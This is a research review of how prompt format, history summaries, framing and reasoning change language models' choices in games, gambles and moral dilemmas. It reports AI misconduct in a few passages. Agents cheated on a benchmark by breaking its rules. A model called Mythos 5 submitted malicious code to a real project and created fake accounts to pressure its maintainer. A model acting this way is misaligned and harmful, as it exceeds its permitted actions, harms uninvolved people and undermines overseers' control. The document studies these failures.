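Goodyear and colleagues compared history formats in their repeated routing game. Eighteen copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played drivers who travel from an origin to a destination in each of 40 rounds. The design follows a 2009 laboratory experiment in which Rapoport and colleagues had 18 people play the same games.

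In Game A, drivers choose between a route through L and a route through R. Each route has a narrow road, which costs each driver 10 points for every driver on it, and a wide road, which always costs 210 points. A route with *n* drivers therefore costs each of them 10*n* + 210 points. Drivers start every round with 400 points and keep whatever they don't spend. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route, and everyone pays 300 points and keeps 100.

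Game B adds a free bridge between L and R, which lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. A driver loses at most 180 points on a narrow road, even if all 18 drivers use it, and always loses 210 on a wide one. Taking the bridge therefore saves a driver at least 30 points over either alternative, whatever the other drivers do, so all 18 take it in equilibrium.

The prompts varied in three ways, for eight formats in total. They reported either the driver's payoffs or its regrets. They included either only the driver's own past routes or also how many drivers had taken each route. They presented this history either as a full chat, with all of the model's earlier replies and reasoning, or as what the paper calls a summary. This summary still lists every round and omits only the earlier replies, so it is closer to a raw history than to counts and averages. The table shows the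 average number of drivers on the bridge in Game B.

| What the prompt reported | Full chat | "Summary" (no earlier replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's routes | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs, own routes | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regrets, everyone's routes | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regrets, own routes | 17.52 | 17.71 |

Removing the earlier replies is the cleanest test of format, because the prompts with and without them contain the same facts about past rounds. In three of the four rows, between six and eight more drivers took the bridge when the replies were removed. In the last row, removing them made almost no difference, because nearly every driver was already taking the bridge.

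Replacing payoffs with regrets gave GPT-4o new information when the prompt listed only its own routes. When the prompt listed everyone's routes, GPT-4o could have calculated its regret from the road costs. In Game B, regret also comes close to revealing the best route, because it is always zero for a driver who takes the bridge and at least 30 for one who doesn't. The increase from 8.25 to 17.52 drivers is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o uses helpful information than that it is sensitive to wording.

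Hiding the other drivers' routes increased the number of drivers on the bridge in every comparison. A perfect reasoner would need no history, because the road costs in the instructions already show that the bridge is cheapest. GPT-4o evidently didn't work this out reliably, and the extra detail seems to have distracted it. In some replies, it predicted where the other drivers would go and then drew the wrong conclusion. This explanation is tentative, because the published examples come from one driver in the last round of one game per format. The paper also doesn't state how many games the models played with each format, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge.

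In Game A with full chats, each route had about nine drivers on average over the whole game, but in any one round most drivers crowded onto the same route. The emptier route had only about 15% of the drivers, compared with about 40% when the prompt left out earlier replies and 50% in equilibrium. If 17 drivers take one route and one takes the other, the 17 keep 20 points each and the last one keeps 180, for an average of about 29 points instead of the 100 they would get from an even split.

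### Is play closer to equilibrium better?

In Game A, leaving out the earlier replies brought drivers closer to equilibrium and raised their payoffs. In Game B, it also brought them closer to equilibrium but generally lowered their payoffs, because at equilibrium all 18 drivers take the bridge route and each loses 360 points. If six drivers took each of the three routes, they would lose 300 on average. Each driver loses fewer points by taking the bridge, but when they all take it, they clog both narrow roads. This is an example of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver worse off.

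The best format therefore depends on whether the experimenter wants the model to match the textbook equilibrium or to stand in for people. GPT-4o came closest to the equilibrium when it was shown regrets and its own routes but not its earlier replies, with an average of 17.71 drivers on the bridge. Reporting payoffs instead of regrets gave an average of 15.90, which is closer to the human drivers' average of 14.82.

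Format also matters less in some games. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt presented past rounds as a table or in sentences, with or without added statistics such as cooperation rates. All four versions listed every round, so the model could have calculated the statistics itself.

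The largest difference in cooperation between any two versions was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Only GPT-5.2's difference was statistically significant. Gemini's difference may be real but too noisy to confirm with 30 games per version. Format may also have had little chance to matter in this game, because the history has much the same content in every round if both players cooperate from the start.

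### Dropping the oldest rounds

The simplest way to shorten a history is to show only the most recent rounds. In the last four rounds of the ten-round example, green paid both times it was chosen and blue failed both times. Showing only these rounds is useful if the chances of a payoff change over time, but misleading if they are fixed, because it leaves out most of the evidence about blue.

In repeated games, models can cooperate less when they see more of the past rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven models play four cooperation games for up to 500 rounds while seeing only the last 0 to 80 rounds. With no history, most models cooperated little. With a few rounds, cooperation usually rose sharply. As the history grew longer, cooperation then fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten. In the prisoner's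 dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw the last 2 rounds and 21% of the time when it saw the last 80.

This may be because a single defection drops out of a two-round history after two rounds but stays in an 80-round history for 80, where it can prompt further retaliation. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds in one game but replaced all but the last two rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so length alone did not cause the decline.

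However, the invented records are false information rather than a new format, and a player who reads that its partner has cooperated 78 times has good reason to cooperate. The study also ran each setting only three times, and some results varied widely between runs.

### Where hand-made summaries stop working

Counts and averages work when a task has a short list of options whose rewards don't depend on anything else. Nie and colleagues also tested models on recommending films, where the reward depends on both the film and the user. An average rating per film wouldn't show which users liked it. A sufficient summary would need running averages and a matrix of how user features vary together. The researchers didn't try one because they thought a language model would struggle to interpret those numbers.

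When software estimated each film's rating for the current user and added an exploration bonus, Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate rose from 7.1% with raw histories to 64.3%, equivalent to 2 and 18 wins out of 28 comparisons. As with the UCB scores that helped Qwen choose between two peers, most of the improvement came from a calculation outside the model.

Long, open-ended tasks are even harder to summarise by formula, because there is no fixed list of options to count and it is hard to know in advance which details will matter. An agent (a model that works through a task with tools such as a web browser or a code editor) may produce hundreds of pages of searches, commands and error messages. Developers therefore usually have a model write the summary.

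### Summaries that models write

When an agent's history nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the software asks a model to summarise it, then replaces the history with the summary so the agent can continue. Developers call this compaction. Many systems do it well before the limit, because models become less accurate as their input grows, even when it still contains everything they need, according to *Slipstream* (2026). Some methods, such as the one in *CompactionRL* (2026), combine a summary of older events with an exact record of the last few steps.

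In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much these summaries hurt performance. They collected 200 search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped the agent a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of 12 models condense the history to about 10% of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary, with only as many further actions as its earlier successful run had needed.

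On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. Its success rate ranged from 46.0% to 68.5% depending on which of the 12 models wrote the summary, and was highest with summaries by Claude Opus 5. The tight limit on actions probably accounts for some of the failures, since even an agent with the full history might sometimes need an extra step. But the limit was the same for all 12 models, so it can't explain why the success rate varied with the summary writer.

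The effect of summarizing the history also depended on where the agent kept its progress. In search tasks, success fell from 52.9% with early summaries to 34.6% with late ones, because most of what the agent had found existed only in the history. In coding tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because the agent's edits remained in the files. Early in the coding tasks, an agent with the edited files and no record of the past did about as well as one with a summary (66.7% against 64.0%).

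Model-written summaries can also introduce errors that counts and averages can't. Failed runs were more likely to include repeated work when a summary left out something critical. Chen and colleagues also found summaries that presented a tentative idea as settled. This occurred in 57% of failures where the agent stopped too early and 46% of those where it ran out of actions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a related problem in which an agent, after compaction, cannot tell a plan it wrote earlier from a fact it observed. The paper surveys 29 summarisation prompts from widely used systems and finds that most include instructions to record decisions and next steps, which makes this confusion more likely.

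A summary can also lose instructions without hurting the agent's score. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied how soon compaction began on three sets of long tasks, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. But in one set, where agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, the summaries dropped some of the prompt's three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Each new summary builds on the last, so a dropped rule is not restored. The first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints.

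GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The missing rules don't explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the goal from its own files, but a request not to touch something may exist only in the conversation. Software can prevent some of these losses by keeping the original instructions outside the summary, as Chen and colleagues did. Instructions that a user adds later would need to be kept there too.

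Leaving out a model's earlier reasoning helped GPT-4o in the traffic games, but it doesn't always help. When Salle and colleagues removed the reasoning before summarising, GPT-5.4's score on replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were unaffected. They used only three papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Model-written summaries add another source of randomness to decision experiments. A model can summarise the same history in many ways, whereas the counts and averages for that history are fixed. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summaries become less stable in length and content as the history grows. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the effect of one summary in a long task also depends on many later actions and summaries, so the final result is a noisy measure of that summary's quality.

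Chen and colleagues generated each summary once and ran the agent from it three times. This design measures how much the agent's behaviour varies after a given summary, but not how much a different summary of the same history would have changed the outcome. Measuring both requires generating several summaries of the same history and running the agent several times from each.

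## Does the same decision in other words get the same choice?

In the traffic games, GPT-4o chose different routes when the prompt left out its earlier replies but kept the same facts about past rounds. Experimenters can also keep the history fixed and change how they describe the decision. They call many such changes framing, but only some of them give the model a reason to choose differently.

### Three changes with one name

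Take the choice between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $110. An experimenter could alter the prompt in any of these ways:

| Change | Altered prompt | Should the choice stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A fair coin decides the gamble: heads pays $110, tails pays nothing | Yes |
| New setting | A shopkeeper can sell a lamp for $50 now, or wait for a collector who has a 50% chance of turning up and would pay $110 | Debatable |
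| Added advice or stakes | The player must pay $100 in rent tonight and has no other money | Not necessarily |

Only rewording should clearly leave the choice distribution alone, because the model has exactly the same facts either way.

There is reason to expect the same choice in a new setting, since the payoffs and probabilities haven't changed, but the setting also brings in facts that the payoffs leave out. If the collector stays away, the shopkeeper can probably still sell the lamp tomorrow, whereas a lost gamble pays nothing. If a model waits for the collector but refuses the gamble, its choice alone doesn't show whether it made a sensible assumption about the lamp or picked up a habit of taking risks from texts about business.

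Adding advice or stakes to a prompt should often change the choice. When only the gamble can cover the rent, a model that still takes the $50 every time has arguably overlooked a good reason to gamble. Advice, like the hint in the five-button game, is also evidence of what the prompt's author wants, so following it is not inconsistent.

### A vote on who survives

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a very large effect from what they present as pure rewording. They asked 82 models from 11 families to vote for A or B. Anyone who votes A survives, and anyone who votes B dies if fewer than half of the voters choose B. Everyone survives if everyone votes A, so the only reason to risk voting B is to protect others who might vote B.

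One prompt (the individual wording) describes the vote by what happens to "you", and the other (the group wording) by who dies and who survives under each majority. Each model answered each prompt 20 times with a single letter. Across all models, B received 70 of 1,640 votes (4.3%) under the individual wording and 1,128 of 1,640 (68.8%) under the group wording. Excluding refusals and unusable replies, of which there were 98 under the individual wording and 166 under the group wording, the rates are 4.5% and 76.5%.

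Wang and Zhang include a table meant to prove that the two prompts are logically equivalent. The equivalence is less clear when each outcome is checked against the text of the prompts.

| Your vote | Result | Individual wording | Group wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Most vote A | You survive | Implied: only B-voters die |
| A | Most vote B | You survive | Everyone survives |
| B | Most vote A | You die | You die |
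| B | Most vote B | Implied: you survive | Everyone survives |
| A | Exact tie | You survive | No rule |
| B | Exact tie | Implied: you survive | No rule |

The gap in the rule for ties can hardly explain the result, because a tie among billions of voters is so unlikely. The implied outcomes matter more. Each wording explicitly states the benefit of the option that the models favoured under it. The individual wording states that A is safe and leaves the reader to infer that a majority for B saves the B-voters, while the group wording states that a majority for B saves everyone and leaves the reader to infer that A is safe.

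The prompts also differ in how clearly they identify the voters. The individual wording includes a sentence requiring every living human to choose. The group wording has no such sentence, and mentions "all people" only when describing the announcement of the results. The number of voters matters to anyone who cares about the others, because a vote for B saves a life among three people if the other two split, while a single vote among eight billion will almost certainly save nobody.

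A model may have voted B under the group wording to protect others, or because it missed that A was safe. One-letter answers can't separate these explanations. Under this wording, models that reasoned before answering voted B 25% of the time, against 81% for those that didn't. This fits the second explanation, although the two groups contained different models. The experiment compared only two texts, so it can't show which of their differences mattered. A better test would add a sentence to the group wording stating that A-voters survive. If most votes for B then disappeared, the lack of that sentence would explain the gap.

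The low temperature of 0.1 may also exaggerate the effect. A rewording that raised a model's probability of voting B from 40% to 60% at temperature 1 would raise it from about 2% to 98% at 0.1. The 20 runs per prompt therefore add little information about each model, so the sample is closer to 82 independent observations per wording than to 1,640.

Even so, the shift appeared in almost every model family. The three Mistral models never voted for B under the individual wording and always did under the group wording. The Claude models never voted for B under the individual wording and never voted for A under the group wording, though they gave no usable answer in over a quarter of runs. The exception was DeepSeek, whose votes for B rose only from 25% to 35%, which could be due to chance. The result is strong evidence that these two texts lead to different votes, but much weaker evidence that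 models' votes change when every fact stays equally clear.

### Reframing thousands of dilemmas

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, FRAGILE, starts from 24,070 choices between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. Language models then rewrote these choices in three ways.

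Value-laden narration retells the scenario so that one value, such as security or care for others, stands out. For example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Time framing rewrites the options to stress near or distant consequences. Vividness turns an option into a scene of action, so "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

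Three small models answered each version ten times at temperature 0.7, and the researchers counted the majority answer as the model's choice. Because choices can flip for reasons unrelated to framing, they also measured flips under paraphrases, which they made by translating the text into another language and back. The table gives the flip rate for framed versions, then for paraphrases.

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
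|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
| Time | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Vivid wording flipped 17.4% of Llama's choices, but plain paraphrases flipped slightly more, so the 17.4% is not clear evidence of a framing effect. Value-laden narration flipped 15 to 26 percentage points more choices than paraphrase did. The three kinds of framing ranked in the same order for GPT-4o-mini and a small Gemini model.

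However, the comparison is not quite fair to the models, because Hwang and colleagues wrote every frame to favour the option the model had first rejected, while a paraphrase favours neither option. If a model had chosen to censor the post, the new narration favoured leaving it up. Time framing gave the rejected option immediate consequences and the chosen one distant consequences.

The published flip rates for value-laden narration measure how easily someone could steer a model away from its first choice, so they overstate how often an undirected retelling would change it. If frames supporting the first choice never caused a flip, picking each frame's direction at random would halve the rates to between 18% and 24%, about the same as for paraphrase. Frames would still be a concern, because a frame moves choices in one direction instead of scattering them in both directions as a paraphrase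 does.

### Did the facts stay the same?

A language model checked every rewritten text and scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it preserved the original facts. A text could pass with a score of 3, which allows one or two minor details to be added or removed. The average score was 4.4 for value-laden narration and 4.9 for the other two kinds. Three human annotators gave similar average scores, but their scores for individual texts agreed with the model's less on facts (a correlation of 0.62) than on any other criterion.

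Two rewrites scored full marks on every criterion but still changed the decision being described. In one original dilemma, sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". The version that emphasises security makes the disaster "certain and absolute" and adds that the sacrifice is the only way to stop it. Another original describes funding a community's "immediate needs", while its long-term version describes funding "enduring needs", which is a different policy.

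Value-laden narration had the lowest score for preserving facts and caused the most flips, so changed facts may account for some of its effect, but the published scores don't show how much. Comparing flip rates for texts that scored 5 with those that scored 3 or 4 would help, although the dilemma about the child shows that even a text with a perfect score can change the facts.

The effect of time framing has a similar problem. It was greatest in triage, where time framing flipped 56% of Mistral's choices, compared with 12.5% for paraphrase. In moral dilemmas, time framing flipped fewer of Llama's and Mistral's choices than paraphrase did. Whether a treatment helps now or over the coming months matters a lot when deciding which patient to treat first, so a model that switches to the option with immediate consequences may be responding to the new wording as medical information.

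### Should and should not

Negation allows a stricter test, because adding one word gives a statement with a known logical relation to the original. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models to agree or disagree with a proposed action in each of 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter has a chance to rob a store. The proposal was either that he should rob it or that he should not. Each model answered each version 30 times.

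Anyone who agrees with one statement should disagree with the other, but a person who thinks the action is permissible but not required can reject both. Human coders found only one response out of 198 that took this middle position, so a consistent model's two agreement rates should add up to about 100%. Elkins and Chun convert every answer into support for the action, but the pattern is easier to see when their figures are converted back into agreement.

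| Models | Agree he "should" | Agree he "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese commercial models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals whether or not they contained "not". Disagreeing with a proposal not to act counts as support for the action, so adding "not" raised measured support for robbery and similar acts from 24% to 77%. A habit of answering "disagree" explains these figures more simply than a change in what the models favour.

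The US models look nearly consistent on average only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the robbery case, they agreed 40% of the time that the man should rob the store and 2% of the time that he should not.

The answer format probably caused some of these contradictions. Models had to give their decision before their reasoning, and the prompt didn't define what agreement meant. A model could answer "disagree" to the statement that the man should not rob the store, then explain why robbery is wrong. Human coders read 102 responses that the scoring rule had counted as support for the action. They judged that 39 did not support it, including 25 that opposed it.

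In the coders' estimates, support for the action fell from 34% with "should" to 26% with "should not". In the agree/disagree answers, it rose from about 28% to 42% on average across the 16 models. The coded sample is small, so its exact figures are uncertain, but it suggests that negation disrupted the models' one-word verdicts more than their moral reasoning. The inconsistency is still just as serious for anyone who uses only the verdict.

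Replacing a word with its opposite is a less exact test. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) compared positively and negatively worded questions about social groups in eight small models. The scenarios didn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice was "unknown". The models' answers were about twice as biased on average when the question was negatively worded. But a person could believe that men are more rational than women without believing that women are more emotional than men, so some of the gap may come from differences between the stereotypes themselves.

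### Gains and losses

The best-known framing experiments on people concern gains and losses. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested for the same tendency in five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and the reasoning model o3.

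Every scenario offered a choice among 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points. Each option is worth 0.5 points on average, so any preference among them reflects an attitude to risk or something in the story. One version of each scenario described the points as gains, and the other described them as a way to prevent or reverse losses. Each of the five models answered each version 25 times. The table shows how often they chose the certain option, with all five models' answers combined.

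| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Naval crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

In the championship scenario, the models chose the riskiest option, an all-out attack, 85.6% of the time when the prompt described losses. This fits prospect theory, but the gain and loss versions describe different games. In the gain version, the score is tied with two minutes left, so a certain half-point lead is very attractive to a coach who only wants to win. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so preventing another half point is useless, while an all-out attack at least sounds like a way back into the game. GPT-4o gave almost exactly this reason for choosing the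 attack. A human coach with no bias about losses might well make the same two choices.

In the career scenario, the models did the opposite and chose the safer option when the prompt described losses. Here too, the versions differ in their facts. The loss version describes widespread layoffs in a declining industry, which is a good reason to take a guaranteed job elsewhere, while the gain version describes growing fields with many opportunities.

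The border dispute is closer to a real test of gain and loss framing, because a rival state has occupied disputed land in both versions. When the prompt presented this as a threat instead of an opportunity, the share of decisions to negotiate fell from 67.5% to 25.2%, and most of the other decisions were to send a matching force. The naval crisis gave a similar result. But the threatening version of the border dispute adds that the land rightfully belongs to the player's state and that inaction means losing it permanently. The models may have responded to these claims as well as to the loss framing.

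Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the problem in mathematical notation, with no story. Both models were almost always indifferent between the options, and when Payne required a choice, they took the certain option every time, for both gains and losses. Payne concludes that the framing effects come from the language of the scenarios. But in its worked answers, o3 takes it as given that value is proportional to points, and a player with that value function is by definition indifferent to risk. The mathematical version therefore removed the language and also specified an attitude to risk, which the stories had left open.

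### The same payoffs in a different story

Payne's scenarios all share the same numbers, so they can be compared with each other. In the English-language gain versions alone, the rate at which the models chose the certain option ranged from 41.6% in the career scenario to 88.8% in the championship game. They chose the riskiest option in most of the games where their team was behind, but chose full military or economic escalation only once in more than 700 English-language decisions.

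That contrast is easy to defend, because a failed attack in a ball game loses the title, while a failed military operation gets people killed. The payoffs in the prompt counted only territory, but o3's explanations also included casualties and the risk of a wider war. A model that ignored these would have followed the payoffs more closely but given worse advice.

The units also differ. Half a point of territory and half a point of "career advancement" have no common scale, so two stories with the same numbers may not pose the same decision. To isolate the effect of the story, an experimenter could tell the model that only the points matter. If choices still varied between stories, it would be harder to attribute the differences to sensible assumptions by the model.

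In games with other players, a story can also change the best choice by changing what each player expects of the others. Suppose two players can each choose to cooperate or play safe. Playing safe always pays 3 points, while cooperating pays 4 if the other player also cooperates and nothing otherwise. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating pays 4*p* on average, which is better than 3 only when *p* is above 75%. A player might reasonably expect 90% cooperation from an old friend and 50% from a business rival. With the same payoffs, the better choice is then to cooperate in a story about friends and to play safe in a story about rivals.

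This argument doesn't apply to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. If a model has instructions to maximize only its own points, the story should make no difference there. Without such instructions, the model may reasonably give weight to a friend's points too. Wang and Zhang cite a 2024 paper by Lorè and Heydari, *Strategic behavior of large language models*, as evidence that framing shifts models' choices in structured tasks. Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the game and on the goals given in the prompt.

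### Instructions and direct questions

To make models less sensitive to framing, Hwang and colleagues told their three models to rely on their core values. In the system message, this instruction lowered the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 20.8% for Llama and from 32.3% to 22.0% for Qwen, but barely changed it for Mistral. At the start or end of the user message, the instruction helped Qwen less and slightly raised the flip rate for Llama and Mistral.

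Telling the models to judge objectively raised flip rates above 50% for all three. With two options, random answers would flip about 50% of the time. Hwang and colleagues note that such instructions also shift the answers to the original, unframed prompts, so an instruction meant to protect a choice from framing can itself influence the choice.

A model's answer to a direct question about an action may also differ from what it does when it can act. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people unconnected to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempted attack caused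 no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. This was true in the recreated tests, but its reasons were invalid, and it had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real. This reasoning doesn't explain all of the attacks, because the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

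## Does reasoning before answering make choices steadier?

Mythos 5 reasoned before it acted, but its reasons were invalid, so writing out reasoning doesn't guarantee a good decision. It does seem to make decisions depend less on the prompt's wording in simple gambles, where the answer can be calculated. In several tasks that call for judgement, reasoning left the prompt's influence in place or increased it.

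### Reasons before and after the choice

Experimenters can ask for reasoning in several ways, and not all of them let the reasoning affect the choice.

| Variant | What the model writes | Can the reasoning shape the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | One option | There is none |
| "Think step by step" | Reasoning, then an option | Yes |
| Repeated reminder, as in the five-button game | The same, but more reliably | Yes |
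| One-sentence reason | An option and a sentence | Only if the sentence comes first |
| Mathematical justification | An option and a short calculation | Only if the calculation comes first |
| Model trained to reason | Long reasoning, then the requested answer | Yes |

Each token a language model writes depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. If a model answers "B, because it pays more often", the words after "B" cannot have shaped the choice. The request for a reason can still have shaped it, because the request is part of the prompt. A reasoning model may also write pages of reasoning that the user never sees before it answers "B", and that reasoning can shape the choice.

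When a model reasons first, the probability of a choice is an average over everything it might write beforehand:

P(choice | prompt) = Σᵣ P(*r* | prompt) × P(choice | prompt, *r*)

Here *r* is one possible piece of reasoning. If almost every *r* leads to the same choice, repeated runs will usually give the same answer, and rewording the prompt will change little. If different reasoning leads to different choices, a prompt can shift the answer by changing which reasoning is likely.

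Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023), in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, tested how the order of reasoning and choice affected three early OpenAI models. The prompt described two slot machines and four past results, such as $51 from machine F and $39, $40 and $26 from machine J. The model then made either one or six more choices. The original prompt required an immediate answer. One variant let the model reason before stating its choice. Another ended with "Thinking step by step I choose Machine", so the next token had to be the choice.

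Having models reason before answering lowered regret compared with the original prompt, but only mentioning step-by-step thinking in the prompt raised it. The oldest model failed to state a choice after reasoning, so the evidence for the benefit of reasoning comes from the other two models.

Temperature also mattered, though Loya and colleagues judged that the prompt mattered more. With a single choice to make, all three models had the lowest regret at temperature 0. With six choices, higher temperatures led to worse first choices and steeper improvement afterwards. The steeper improvement is weak evidence of learning, because a model that starts badly has more room to improve.

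The experiment followed up work by Binz and Schulz, who used a single prompt and found that the oldest model did not tend to explore early and exploit later, as people do. With a different prompt, the model's regret fell over the six choices, as people's does.

### Three pairs of gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. All of them chose between the options in these three pairs:

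| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

In a second version of each pair, the amounts were losses, so the option with the better average switched. The prompt either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past outcomes for each option. It asked for the chosen option's letter only, the letter "plus one brief sentence for explanation", or the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. With the options shown in both orders, this made 324 questions per model. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 1.

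Ge and colleagues compared the models' choices with those of a player who always takes the higher average payoff. The seven commercial models fell into two groups. The choices of the three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this player's. Correlations were below 0.5 for the other four, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Neither group chose much like people. The closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's choices.

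The two groups remained when the researchers reworded the prompt's opening for eight of the models. However, six of the 20 models are intermediate training versions from one family, Olmo 3, so the models are not all independent cases.

### How steady were the choices?

Let *p* be the share of runs in which a model picks option A. Each measure below is an average over questions and has a maximum of 1.

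| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Average of *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger |
| Order consistency | 1 − average gap in *p* between the two option orders |
| Prompt consistency | 1 − average gap between the highest and lowest *p* across the three explanation requests |
| Frame consistency | 1 − average of \|*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))\| |

A model that always picks the first option listed has a decisiveness of 1 and an order consistency of 0. It gives the same answer every time it sees the same prompt, but that answer depends entirely on the order of the options.

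Option order had almost no effect on the commercial reasoning models, and framing and explanation requests had little. All three factors strongly affected the conversational models. With only ten runs per question, some inconsistency is noise. A model that picked A half the time in both orders would average an order consistency of only about 0.82. However, Ge and colleagues found that increasing the runs to 50 barely changed the overall results, so noise doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

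The order result is the clearest evidence of steadiness, because swapping two options changes nothing relevant. Frame consistency is harder to interpret, because gaining 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes rather than two descriptions of the same one. In pair 2, a cautious player would choose the certain gain of 3,500. The same player would also choose the certain loss of 3,500, because an 80% chance of losing 5,000 is riskier and worse on average. Both choices are sensible, but together they give a frame consistency of 0, the worst possible score. A player who avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses, as prospect theory predicts, gets a perfect score.

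The measures may also overstate how consistent people are. People's order and frame consistency was closer to the reasoning models' than to the conversational models'. But the researchers pooled all 360 people into one set of choice rates, and a group that split evenly on every question would score 1 on all three kinds of consistency. People were less decisive than any commercial model, so part of their apparent consistency may come from disagreement among them.

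### Stated odds and lists of outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn odds from experience than when they read them. Ge and colleagues tested a version of this in which the player reads a list of outcomes instead of playing. They call the difference the description-history gap.

When given lists, every commercial model chose less like a player who takes the option with the higher average. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. People chose more like that player when given lists.

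With a list, the model has to work out the averages itself, which older models often did badly in Harris and Slivkins's tests. They also found that giving models tools for this kind of task didn't consistently help. The length of the list is a less likely cause, because many models did better with 100 outcomes than with 20, although longer lists also give clearer evidence.

The lists don't contain quite the same information as the odds. In pair 1, option A is better by only 0.36 on average, and a random list of 20 outcomes per option will make B look better about 46% of the time. A player who switches to B after reading a list that favors it is using the evidence correctly, so a changed choice isn't necessarily a mistake.

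Most of the open-weight reasoning models also had large gaps between stated odds and lists. The researchers fitted a parameter for how closely a model's choices follow differences in value, from near 0 for random choice to a cap of 1,000. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the parameter fell from 1,000 with stated odds to 7 with lists for gains, and from 403 to 0.82 for losses. Training models to reason therefore didn't reliably make their choices independent of how the prompt presented the gambles.

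### A sentence or a calculation

Most conversational models came closer to the higher average payoff when asked for one sentence of explanation than when asked for the letter alone. Asking for a mathematical explanation often left them further from it than the one-sentence request did. Both requests moved Claude Haiku further away. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed considerably when the prompt asked for mathematics.

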